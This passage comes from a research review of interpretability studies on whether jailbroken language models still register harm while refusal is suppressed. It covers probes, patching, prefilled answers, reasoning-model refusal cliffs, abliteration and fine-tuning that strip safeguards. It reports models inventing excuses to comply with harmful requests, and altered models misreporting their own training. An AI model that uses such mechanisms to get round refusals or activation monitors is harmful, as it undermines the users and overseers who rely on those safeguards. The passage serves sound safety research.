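If $r$ is not zero, a small step against it lowers refusal without changing the harm reading. Suppose $g = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\hat{u} = (1, 0)$. Refusal then depends partly on harm, because the first component of $g$ is 0.6. But $r$ is $(0, 0.8)$, so an input can move along the second axis until the model answers, without changing the harm reading. The researchers call $r$ a refusal-escape direction. They argue that removing every such direction would compete with what the model needs to be helpful.

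The argument shows how a model's recognition of harm could survive a jailbreak, but not how often it does. It assumes that the harm-sensitive directions exist, and it concerns small continuous changes, whereas a real jailbreak swaps or adds whole words. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues found that in successful jailbreaks, the shift from refusing to answering lay largely along the part of the answer-or-refuse direction outside the harm-sensitive directions. This fits the surviving-recognition hypothesis, provided they identified all the directions that matter for harm, since any they missed would count as outside.

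### The fewest changes that restore refusal

Researchers can also start from the behaviour, by finding what restores refusal and then testing whether it is related to harm. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) does this one prompt at a time with a method called LOCA. Kumar and Ahuja argue that averaging over many jailbreaks can hide differences, because different attacks may work in different ways, and the same attack may work differently on requests about violence than on requests about hacking.

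LOCA compares a plain request that the model refused with a jailbroken version that it answered. It looks for features in the jailbroken prompt that make the model refuse when they are reset to their values in the plain request. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, so that people can try to interpret them.

1. The method pairs each token of the jailbroken prompt with one from the plain request, repeating or skipping tokens of the plain request to make the lengths equal. The template tokens pair up one to one.
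2. For every token and every feature, it estimates how much resetting that feature would reduce the gap between the model's predictions for its first word on the two prompts.
3. It makes the change with the largest estimated reduction, runs the rest of the model again and recalculates all the estimates.
4. It repeats this up to 20 times.

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $h_i$ is the activation of token $i$ in the jailbroken prompt, $h^{\text{plain}}_i$ the activation of its partner, and $v$ the direction of a feature, the estimated change in the gap is

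$$d(i, v) = \big[\nabla_{h_i} \mathrm{KL} \cdot v\big]\,\big[(h^{\text{plain}}_i - h_i) \cdot v\big].$$

The first bracket is how fast the gap changes as the activation moves along the feature, and the second is how far the patch would move the activation. If the gap shrinks by 0.5 per unit and the plain value is 3 units higher, the estimated change is −1.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, these estimates correlated at 0.81 with the actual changes and were least accurate in the earliest layer tested.

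The jailbreaks came from Kirch and colleagues' collection. In 225 pairs for Llama and 438 for Gemma 3 27B, the model refused the plain request but complied with the jailbreak. According to the text, the researchers tested 140 of the Gemma 3 pairs, but the caption to the main results gives 50 requests. In Llama, LOCA restored refusal with an average of 6 to 8 patches in early layers, and by layer 7 it succeeded on every pair. In Gemma 3, it took an average of 9 patches and worked reliably only from about layer 36. Two earlier methods, adapted for the comparison, usually failed even after 20 patches. They averaged their estimates over all tokens and chose all their patches at the start, and LOCA did worse when the researchers gave it the same limitations.

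Each patch changes one feature at one token, whereas the steering in Arditi and colleagues' study was applied at every token of the prompt. The small number of patches doesn't favour either hypothesis, because either a lost perception of harm or a blocked refusal could depend on a few features.

"Restoring refusal" here means only that the first token of the reply matches the first token of the original refusal. In about 10% of the successful Llama jailbreaks, the reply already began with the same word as the refusal, in some cases because the model first refused and then complied. Kumar and Ahuja graded whole replies for 50 Llama pairs after all 20 patches, and fewer jailbreaks succeeded than with the earlier methods. That supports the ranking of the methods but doesn't show that 6 to 8 patches produce a full refusal.

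The first-word target matters more in later layers, where the activations increasingly determine what the model will say next. Patching in Gemma 3 was more successful in deeper layers, which is consistent with the patches restoring the opening of a refusal rather than a judgement of harm. The results in Llama's early layers are harder to explain this way.

### Harm concepts, refusal concepts or neither

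In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly chose tokens in the user's message. By layer 15, it mostly chose the template tokens and punctuation. This resembles the shift that Zhao and colleagues described from the request to the start of the answer, but we can't tell what a patch restores from its position.

Kumar and Ahuja interpreted the features for only one jailbreak, an evolved template around a request about obtaining firearms illegally. At layer 11, two patches restored refusal. One strengthened a feature at a template token just before the answer, where it is normally active after harmful requests. The other weakened a feature at a punctuation mark in the prompt; this feature is normally active after requests to write code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak had suppressed "a refusal concept associated with harmful prompts" and made the request resemble harmless programming.

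The template-token feature could represent harm, refusal or both, because a safety-trained model refuses most of the requests that activate it. The programming feature seems to reflect the kind of task the model takes the prompt to be, rather than harm or refusal. If so, this jailbreak worked partly by changing the apparent task, which could lower perceived harm or only make the model more likely to comply.

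At layer 3, five patches restored refusal, and none of them strengthened a recognisable harm feature.

| Patch at layer 3 | What usually activates the feature | Change | Gap after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generic text, with no clear pattern | Weakened | 4.03 |
| 2 | Newsletters, cookies and log-in pages | Weakened | 2.71 |
| 3 | Text about chemical companies | Weakened | 0.99 |
| 4 | The same feature, at another token | Weakened | 0.77 |
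| 5 | Harmless chat questions | Strengthened | 0.40 |

The researchers interpret most of these changes as removing signs of harmlessness that the jailbreak had added. The last patch seems to add such a sign but still helps restore refusal, so they suspect they misread that feature. They may have misread the others too, because a feature in such an early layer can affect the reply in ways that are largely unrelated to the text that usually activates it.

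The early patches are even harder to interpret because LOCA worked about as well when the researchers paired the tokens of the user's message at random, so the patches don't depend on restoring what a particular word contributed. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens of a plain harmful request carry similar safety information, so almost any of them can supply it. If so, part of what the patches restore may be a harm signal spread across the request. But the search accepts any change that brings back the first word of a refusal. The researchers also did not apply the same patches to benign requests inside the same jailbreak, where the answers should stay mostly unchanged if the patches restore a judgement of harm.

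LOCA identifies features that can change the outcome, but what they represent is unclear. The one interpreted case offers some support for the view that a jailbreak can affect a model's representations of both harm and refusal. It can't show how the other 224 Llama jailbreaks worked, or whether different types of attack need different repairs.

### Harm signals in deployed models

Most of these studies used open models that are small by current standards, but two companies have tested probes on much larger models of their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested it on about 7,000 attempts by people hired to break the model's safeguards, with a threshold that flagged 0.1% of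 ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes on fewer layers did worse.

A large model's activations still contain a readable sign of harm during most of these jailbreaks. But the probe reads the answer as well as the request, and a flag at any point in the answer counts as a detection. The signal could first appear when the model starts writing harmful text, so the result can't show that the model recognised the harm in time to refuse. The probe also flagged benign scientific requests more often than separate classifier models did, which suggests that it responds partly to subject matter.

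*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the input, and none was trained on jailbreaks or narrative rewrites. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector missed and the share of benign conversations about security that it flagged.

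| Detector | Missed, plain attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, narrative rewrites | Flagged, benign conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, peak of a running average | 11.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 75.4% |
| The probe selected for further tests | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 19.7% |

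The two linear probes are trained in the same way but differ in how they combine the scores of individual tokens. Averaging the scores misses most known jailbreaks, while taking the peak catches nearly all of them. If 20 tokens of a request score 1 and 180 tokens of surrounding text score 0, the average is 0.1, although the peak is still 1. A low average may therefore reflect a longer prompt rather than a loss of perceived harm. But taking the peak also flags three-quarters of the benign security conversations, so much of what it detects must be the topic.

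The selected probe is more selective and still catches 97.6% of the known jailbreaks. This figure may overstate how often the model recognises harm during a successful attack, because Kramár and colleagues did not limit the set to jailbreaks that worked on Gemini or test harmless requests in the same wrappers. They did check that the model's responses to the narrative rewrites were harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of those rewrites, about twice as many as Gemini missed when prompted to classify the text. Rewriting evidently made the harm harder to find in the text itself, but the probe also missed some harm that the model could identify when prompted. This agrees with the results from the smaller models, where rewriting weakened the harm signal more than suffixes did.

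In both systems, software outside the model acts on the reading, so a monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the signal to refuse. Anthropic tried a version on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the combined system would have refused 0.05%. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic needs monitors that read activations because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's team does not yet consider its tools for translating activations into text reliable enough to be a primary defence.

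## What the model registers while it writes the answer

Most of the readings so far were taken at or before the first word of the reply. But each token the model generates becomes part of the text it processes next, so its harm signal can change after the request has ended. Chua and colleagues found that the signal returned during answers to rewritten requests that had registered as harmless.

### Prefilled answers leave the request untouched

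Prefilled answers are the simplest case because the attack adds nothing to the user's message. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Alex Kwon made chat models begin their replies with a short phrase of agreement. A probe scored harm from 0 to 1 at the last token of the prompt.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, plain | Refused, prefilled | Average harm reading where the model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
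| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.98 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% | 5% | 0.98 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.91 |
| Phi-3-medium 14B | 100% | 15% | 0.96 |

The attack can't change these harm readings, because the supplied opening comes after the token that the probe reads. The study does show that the models register strong harm in these requests before the opening, so recognising harm is not sufficient for refusal. These readings give no evidence about suffixes, personas or rewrites, which change the text that the model reads before the probe's token.

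Kwon also reports that requests the model answered had harm scores as high as those it refused. This is expected because the refusals come from the plain condition and the two groups contain nearly the same requests. With a weaker opening, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 41 requests and answered 29, which allowed a better comparison. A randomly chosen refused request had a higher harm score than a randomly chosen answered one 63 to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. So the strength of the harm signal still affects whether the model refuses, but a strong enough opening can outweigh it.

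### What keeps the answer going

In the same model, Kwon tried to restore refusal by adding the harm direction to the supplied opening and the next 18 tokens. This restored refusal on 42% of harmful requests, and adding the direction to only the first half of that stretch worked just as well. Adding it to only the second half restored refusal on only 6%, even at double strength.

A broader edit worked better. Kwon averaged the activations over the early generated tokens, once while the model was refusing plain requests and once while it was complying under the attack, and added the difference to new attacked runs:

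$$h' = h + \big(\bar{s}_{\text{plain}} - \bar{s}_{\text{attack}}\big).$$

This edit restored refusal on 74% of 100 requests that were not used to compute the averages, while a random vector of the same length restored it on none. The edit raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. On Phi-3-mini, it restored refusal on 69% of requests.

The plain average comes from a model that is already writing a refusal, so the difference includes that state as well as any harm signal. When Kwon added the harm direction to the generated tokens alone, it restored at most 3%. The two edits may differ in strength, but the comparison suggests that the refusing state caused most of the plain average's effect.

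Kwon then blocked the first nine generated tokens from attending to the supplied opening. The share of replies with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens left it at 50%. In the base model, which has no learned refusal to suppress, the same edit reduced the share from 64% to 25%. The opening seems to work mainly because language models continue the text they are given, not because it switches off a harm signal. This fits the surviving-recognition hypothesis and is close to what Wei and colleagues called competing objectives.

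Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the attention heads involved in this competition. They studied an attack similar to prefilling the answer in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, silencing heads one at a time. They called a head a safety head if silencing it made harmful answers more common, and a continuation head if silencing it made them rarer. In Llama 2, amplifying three safety heads fivefold lowered the attack success rate on AdvBench from 16% to 4.4%. Amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%.

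The opposition between the two types is partly built into their definitions, and a test on harmless text would be needed to show whether the name "continuation heads" is accurate. Deng and colleagues also tested the safety heads on Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion task, in which the correct reply to a harmful request is a word of agreement. Silencing Llama 2's safety heads reduced the share of harmful requests that the model judged harmful from 89% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5, silencing them changed nothing, but amplifying them fivefold reduced the share from 97.1% to 44.6%, presumably because a stronger push towards refusal interfered with producing the word of agreement.

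The safety heads therefore seem to support recognition of harm in Llama 2 and refusal in Qwen2.5. A jailbreak that weakened these heads could lower the perception of harm in Llama 2 but only block refusal in Qwen2.5. Deng and colleagues have not yet tested whether the same competition explains jailbreaks that use suffixes or role-play.

### Recognition that arrives late

With a prefilled answer, the model has registered the harm before the reply begins. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the model recognized the harm later. An obfuscation attack on Claude 3.5 Haiku hid a dangerous word that the model had to decode before it could answer. The paper uses transcoders to trace which features contributed to each word of the reply.

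The model wrote the hidden word without first representing its meaning. Separate features supplied parts of the spelling, which came together only in the output. The model therefore had no representation of a harmful request when it began to reply.

After the model wrote the word, two features related to harmful requests or refusals became active, but only at about 30% and 10% of their strength when the request was made plainly. The model seemed to have represented the dangerous subject without connecting it to what the user wanted. That connection appeared once the model had restated the request in its own words, when features for the specific request reached about 80% of their usual strength. By then it was in the middle of a sentence and had about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal at that point. It gave some harmful information, finished the sentence and then refused.

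The researchers tested the missing connection by activating a feature for the specific request as soon as the hidden word appeared. This could make the model refuse immediately, but activating features for the word in general never made refusal the most likely outcome.

Each hypothesis explains part of this reply. At the first word, the model does not perceive the harm, but the jailbreak did not lower that perception, because it had never formed. Later in the sentence, the model registers the harm and continues anyway. Late recognition is thus a third possibility, in which the harm signal appears only as the model writes. A measurement that stops at the start of the answer would miss this later signal and count the case as lost perception.

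This was one prompt on one model, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues expect other jailbreaks to work differently. Their method also can't show why a feature stayed inactive, and it misses much of what attention does. In a follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which the team presents as informal notes, two of the researchers tried a less disguised version of the prompt, and the model refused it. They expected the features for the specific request to cause the refusal, but found none.

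The model also refused when the request was changed to a harmless one on the same subject, but its reply described the original harmful request. After opening with a refusal, it seems to have completed the sentence with something it would plausibly refuse. The tendency to write coherent text can therefore sustain a refusal as well as a harmful answer, so a refusal does not show that the model has understood what the user asked.

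In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested many more models for recognition of harm that the models don't act on. They started the models' answers with harmful text ranging from tens to thousands of tokens long. They took activations for their harm probes from the last token written and from the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, which they inserted again partway through the answer. Probes on the inserted tokens were over 99.5% accurate across model families, while probes on the last written token were consistently less accurate.

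The models often refused when they continued from the inserted template tokens. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of harmful requests after a 100-token opening. With them, it refused over 95%, even after 500-token openings.

The inserted tokens mark the start of a new turn, where safety training has taught the model to decide whether to refuse. The model may therefore be judging the text for the first time there, rather than revealing a judgement it made while writing. The experiment does show that the model can recognise the harm from what it has written, and that it seldom acts on this during ordinary writing. Even when the model recognises the harm at these tokens, it may not refuse. In a distilled DeepSeek model, the probe detected nearly all the harmful text, but inserting the tokens restored refusal less reliably.

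*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) also argues that the drive to write coherent text often overrides recognition of harm. However, its method takes the signal from a safety-enhanced version of the model, which may recognise more harm than the version that writes the answer.

### Reasoning models and the refusal cliff

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so a harm or refusal signal can change over hundreds of tokens. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal signal with a probe that predicts refusal from last-layer activations. They examined models that often answer harmful requests, including some distilled from (trained on the reasoning of) the larger DeepSeek-R1. In these models, the refusal score rose and stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped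 sharply at the template tokens that close it. Models with better safety behaviour, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

Yin, Leong and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff, and conclude that the models recognise the harm but suppress their intention to refuse. They attribute the drop to a small set of attention heads. Silencing 3% of the heads brought attack success rates below 10%. For comparison, two of the distilled models gave harmful answers to 31% and 32% of the requests in one test set before any changes. A model that refused more requests of every kind would also give fewer harmful answers, so the effect of silencing the heads should also be tested on harmless requests.

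The high score during the reasoning is weaker evidence than it seems that the model recognizes harm. In the probe's training data, the refusals all followed harmful requests and the other examples came from ordinary chats, so the probe may detect harm, refusal or both. The researchers also trained it only on final tokens, so a high score in the middle of the reasoning could reflect the words the model is writing, such as a remark that something is illegal. When the reasoning ends, the model prepares the first word of its answer, and the score could fall only because that answer will comply. The drop is compatible with the model still recognizing the harm, but a probe trained on harm alone would be a better test.

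In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a collapse at the start of the reasoning instead of the end. They took refusal directions from ordinary chat models and measured them in three distilled DeepSeek reasoning models from the same families. The refusal signal was similar in both kinds of model while they read a harmful prompt, but in the reasoning models it fell at the first generated token. Yin, Leong and colleagues also studied all three of these reasoning models, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement.

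A refusal direction taken from a chat model could give a low reading at a reasoning model's first token whether or not the model goes on to refuse. A chat model that is about to refuse usually opens with an apology, but the reasoning models nearly always opened with a word such as "Okay", even when they later refused.

The start of the reasoning does affect the outcome, though. When Yang, Yu and colleagues forced the models to start their reasoning with a single safety-related word, the attack success rate on plain harmful requests fell from 37% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter one. They also trained an artificial token for the same position. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it cut the success rate to 2% for plain requests, but only from 62% to 25% for requests with optimised suffixes. They suggest that jailbreaks often act earlier, by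 changing the model's assessment of harm. That would fit the lost-perception hypothesis, but a suffix could also weaken the token's effect on refusal and leave the assessment unchanged.

### When writing changes the judgement

The reasoning can help determine whether the model refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, then five answers from each chain. Answers that shared a chain were more alike than answers that shared only a prompt.

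They then examined prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the chain. In a distilled DeepSeek model, the first sentence of the chain often determined the outcome. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome was settled more gradually.

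Yong and Bach (2025) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that a model's reasoning can also lower its perception of harm. They studied models that had become more compliant after training on mathematics, science or code. Without any jailbreak in the prompt, these models sometimes invented an excuse for a harmful request, such as assuming that the user was doing research. In more than 85% of these cases, the model also correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in its reasoning.

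In 102 examples from one 7-billion-parameter model, s1.1, these excuses lowered the score for perceived harm by 2.9 on average and raised the score for compliance by 3.1. These changes come from comparing the model's activations before and after each excuse. When the model rewrote each sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, the replacement hardly changed either score. Adding the perceived-harm direction back after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

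This is evidence for lost perception, but the loss occurs during the reply and comes from the model's own text. An excuse describes an innocent situation, so the activations at its end may reflect that situation more than a new judgement of the request. The same doubt applies to any harm reading taken while a model writes. Kwon found a clear example in the prefill study, where the reading along the harm direction at the start of the reply fell from 2.80 for plain harmful requests to 0.22 with the prefilled opening. An unrelated, harmless opening lowered it further, to −0.82, although the request was just as harmful. Yong and Bach restored refusals by adding a harm direction, but this doesn't remove the doubt, because adding one can cause refusal even when a loss of perceived harm was not why the model complied.

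If this interpretation is right, perceiving harm and acting on it are no longer separate stages in these models. The model may recognise the harm, write an excuse, and then process the request together with that excuse. The excuse is part of the model's response to the harm, but it also changes the context in which the model next judges the request. A stronger tendency to comply could therefore cause the model to perceive less harm, whereas the lost-perception hypothesis assumes the reverse.

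Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried to separate the effects of activations and written reasoning in a distilled DeepSeek model. Steering against refusal reversed it in 39% of cases when they kept the original reasoning fixed, 70% when they removed the reasoning, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. The new reasoning alone kept 48% of that last effect after steering stopped, so the text can carry the change forward. A weak harm signal late in a jailbroken model's reasoning could therefore result from compliance that began earlier. Researchers could check this by keeping the written reasoning fixed while they restore the harm and refusal signals one at a time.

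## Whether a jailbroken model still says the request is harmful

Another way to find out whether a model recognises harm is to ask it. Yong and Bach gave 313 harmful requests to reasoning models that had become more compliant, following each request with a question about whether it was safe or unsafe. The models answered "unsafe" 95 to 99% of the time, yet without the question they gave harmful answers to 60 to 95% of the same requests. The set contained no harmless requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

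Asking a jailbroken model whether a request is harmful is a different test from reading its activations as it answers, because the question changes the prompt. The model has to classify the request, and the question draws attention to possible harm, so the model may reach a judgement it would not have reached while simply answering. Even if it reaches the same judgement either way, that judgement may have had no effect on its reply. Conversely, a model trained to be agreeable may call a request safe even though its activations still represent the request as harmful.

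### Asking models with altered weights

When researchers ask a model whether a request is harmful, the instructions in a jailbreak prompt can affect its answer. If they alter the model's weights instead, they can ask about the request without a jailbreak prompt. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared three ways of altering Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewards harmful answers, and abliteration, which permanently removes a refusal direction from the weights.

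All six altered models scored close to the maximum for harmfulness on AdvBench and one other set of requests. Their results differed more on a third set. The original Llama complied with 23% of those requests, the fine-tuned version with 46%, the abliterated version with 78%, and the version trained by reinforcement learning with 81%.

Kabir and Tiganj then asked each model three questions about harmful requests: how far the request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. The models trained by reinforcement learning gave much the same judgements as the originals. The fine-tuned models' judgements collapsed in both the Qwen and Llama families. Abliteration weakened the judgements somewhat in Qwen but left them close to the maximum in Llama.

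So a model can answer nearly every harmful request and still rate those requests as violations that a safe assistant should refuse. The abliterated Llama had lost almost all of its refusal direction but still judged the requests correctly, so its judgement can't have depended much on that direction. This agrees with the reply-inversion task, in which subtracting the refusal direction didn't change the models' judgements of harmful requests. In Qwen, the direction may carry some information about harm, or removing it may have disturbed something else.

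The collapse after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning also damaged the models' general abilities. Llama's score fell from 60.3 to 23.6 on a test of following instructions and from 76.9 to 2.4 on arithmetic problems. The questions about harm required the model to match ratings to letters. A model this impaired may no longer be able to do that, so its answers are weak evidence that it had stopped recognising harm. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that they trained each model only once and didn't fully match the training settings. Some of the damage may therefore come from the settings rather than from fine-tuning itself.

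Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, found that a similar kind of reinforcement learning did change a model's judgement. They asked Gemma 3 12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, before and after the training. Instead of taking the one digit the model would write, they weighted every digit $i$ by the probability $p(i)$ that the model gave it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rating}] = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,p(i).$$

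The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96. This is evidence that jailbreaks reduce the model's perception of harm, though only partly, since 5.96 is still in the upper half of the scale.

The two studies may not conflict. Most AdvBench requests are blatantly harmful, so a model could perceive them as somewhat less harmful and still rate them near the maximum. Russinovich and colleagues used a different model and took their requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories and leaves more room for ratings to fall. Both studies asked only about harmful requests, so a model that rated everything as harmful would have looked unimpaired to Kabir and Tiganj, and Gemma's lower ratings could reflect a general shift towards lower numbers.

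### What models say about themselves

Kabir and Tiganj also asked the models about their own behaviour, and these answers were much less reliable. In the published examples, the abliterated Qwen and the Qwen trained by reinforcement learning answered that they were no more likely than a typical safety-trained assistant to comply with harmful requests. The two Llama models altered in the same ways correctly answered that they were more likely to comply, but the original Llama gave the same answer about itself. All three Llama models also rated themselves as very likely to refuse. When asked whether training had changed their behaviour, the altered Llama models described harmless fine-tuning that had never happened.

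A model can therefore judge a request correctly and still mispredict its own response. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, reached a more favourable conclusion about self-reports. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which can make a model harmful in unrelated areas, and then on correct answers or secure code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first round of training, then fell to 0.19 after the second. Across 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79.

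However, the trivia models had learned to give wrong answers, and their description of themselves as harmful may have been another wrong answer. The models trained on insecure code provide a partial check, since they also rated themselves as more harmful than the originals did, though less so than the trivia models (0.36 compared with 0.62). After the corrective training, the trivia models rated their harmfulness at only 0.14 on average, while their measured harmfulness was 0.43, so their self-reports matched the direction of the change better than its size. These ratings also concern a model's general character, and a model could describe itself as harmful without recognising the harm in a particular request.

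### Prompting the model to use its judgement

If a compliant model still recognises harm, reminding it to consider harm before answering might restore refusal. Kabir and Tiganj tested this on AdvBench by adding an instruction to think about whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. The table shows how this affected the harmfulness of the answers, rated from 1 to 5, and gives the results of two other tests. In the last test, they put the original model's refusal direction back into the altered model's activations.

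| Altered model | Judgement of harmful requests | Harmfulness, before and after the reminder | Refusal after restoring the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | Close to the original | 5.00 to 1.00 | Partly recovered |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | Close to the original | 5.00 to 2.70 | Partly recovered |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | Collapsed | 4.8 to 4.1 | Not recovered |
| Llama, fine-tuning | Collapsed | 4.9 to 2.5 | Not recovered |
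| Qwen, abliteration | Somewhat weakened | Moderate fall | Strongly recovered |
| Llama, abliteration | Close to the maximum | Larger fall | Strongly recovered |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that the reminder works after reinforcement learning because the model has kept its awareness of harm, and that it has a negligible effect after fine-tuning because the model has lost that awareness. The Qwen results fit this account, but the Llama results don't. The fine-tuned Llama's score fell by 2.4 points, slightly more than the 2.3 points for the Llama trained by reinforcement learning, and its final score was also lower.

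The fine-tuned Llama may have kept some recognition of harm that the questions didn't detect. Or the reminder may have made it refuse without recognising any harm, since the reminder itself mentions harm and refusal. A badly impaired model might also have produced confused text when given the longer prompt, and confused text scores low for harmfulness. Giving the models the same reminder with harmless requests would show whether they refused selectively.

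Reinforcement learning seems to have made the models more compliant in general. When asked about things that don't exist, the altered Qwen invented information 99% of the time and the altered Llama 97%, up from 61% and 16% in the originals. The researchers then briefly trained both models to admit when they couldn't do something. Llama's rate of invention fell to 2%, but its compliance with harmful requests fell only from 81% to 76%. A strong push to comply could explain why these models answer requests they judge harmful, an explanation similar to the competing objectives Wei and colleagues proposed. But fine-tuning raised the rate of invention about as much, so a high rate doesn't show whether a model has kept its judgement of harm or seems to have lost it.

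### What changed inside the altered models

Kabir and Tiganj also compared the altered models' activations with the originals' at each layer, using two measures of whether prompts that one model represents as similar are also similar in the other. Reinforcement learning changed these similarities least, and mostly in later layers. Fine-tuning changed them most. Abliteration changed them slightly in Qwen's early layers and more in deeper ones, while the altered Llama diverged from the original much earlier. The measures cover everything the activations represent, so a high score doesn't show that a model has kept its representation of harm in particular.

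The refusal direction gives a more specific comparison. After reinforcement learning, harmful and harmless prompts remained much further apart along the original refusal direction than after fine-tuning. Abliteration removed nearly all of the difference. To restore the direction, the researchers measured how far the activation $h$ extended along it in the altered model and in the original, and closed the gap:

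$$h' = h + \lambda\,(\alpha_{\text{original}} - \alpha_{\text{altered}})\,v, \qquad \alpha = h \cdot v.$$

Here $v$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. If a prompt's activation has a component of 4 along $v$ in the original model and 1 in the altered model, then $\lambda = 1$ adds 3 units along $v$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers tried several layers and values of $\lambda$ and reported the best result for each model.

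The strong recovery after abliteration is unsurprising, because the patch puts back what the edit removed. After reinforcement learning, the models still had much of their refusal signal, and bringing it back to its original level only partly restored refusal. Something else must therefore also affect whether they comply, perhaps a stronger tendency to agree or a change in how later layers use the signal. Most studies of prompt jailbreaks instead find a weakened refusal signal, as Chowdhury and colleagues did under role-play.

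### Fine-tuning that leaves the harm score intact

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to comply, but they measured its harm score instead of asking it for a judgement. They trained it on between 50 and 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The model began to accept harmful requests that it had not seen in training, but its harm score for those requests hardly changed, however many examples they used.

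The request is exactly the same before and after fine-tuning, so no wrapper or new final token can distort the score, as one can under prompt jailbreaks. But a stable score is also easier to get here. The training examples used answers the model itself had generated, so its weights may have needed only small changes, and the same text would then produce almost the same activations at the end of the request. Kabir and Tiganj's fine-tuning was far more disruptive, which may be why their models' judgements collapsed. An activation score and a model's answer to a question can also disagree, because the model may still represent harm but have lost the ability to report it.

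Zhao and colleagues then examined the last template token, where they had argued that models mainly represent refusal. They subtracted the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now accepted. Adding this direction to harmless requests still made the model refuse at high rates, though the effect weakened slightly with more training examples.

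They take this as a sign that the refusal representation survives fine-tuning, but the result also complicates their account of the template token. The model complied with both groups of requests, so the direction can't come from a difference in its final decision. The token must still carry information that separates harmful from harmless requests, which could be a judgement of harm or a leftover refusal signal that no longer determines the reply.

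### From altered weights to jailbreak prompts

Like the tests with prefilled answers, these experiments show that a model can recognise harm and still not refuse. But they can't show that the model still recognises harm under any particular jailbreak prompt. The experiments alter the model's weights and leave the request unchanged, whereas many jailbreaks change the text the model has to judge. An obfuscated request may hide the harm, and some persuasive rewrites turned Zhao and colleagues' harm score negative.

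Some prompt attacks resemble changes to a model's weights more than others do. Optimised suffixes suppress a refusal direction, much as abliteration removes one, and they leave the words of the request unchanged. A prefilled answer also leaves the request unchanged and pushes the model to continue complying, which loosely resembles the general compliance that reinforcement learning produced. Supervised fine-tuning that broadly damages a model's abilities has no obvious counterpart among prompt attacks.

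Unlike altered weights, a jailbreak prompt affects the model only while it is in the conversation, so asking about the plain request in a new conversation shows only how the model judges the request without the jailbreak. If researchers leave the jailbreak in place, a reply of "harmless" could mean that the model failed to recognise the harm or that it is still following the jailbreak's instructions. A reply of "harmful" could mean that it recognised the harm all along or that the question made it consider harm for the first time.

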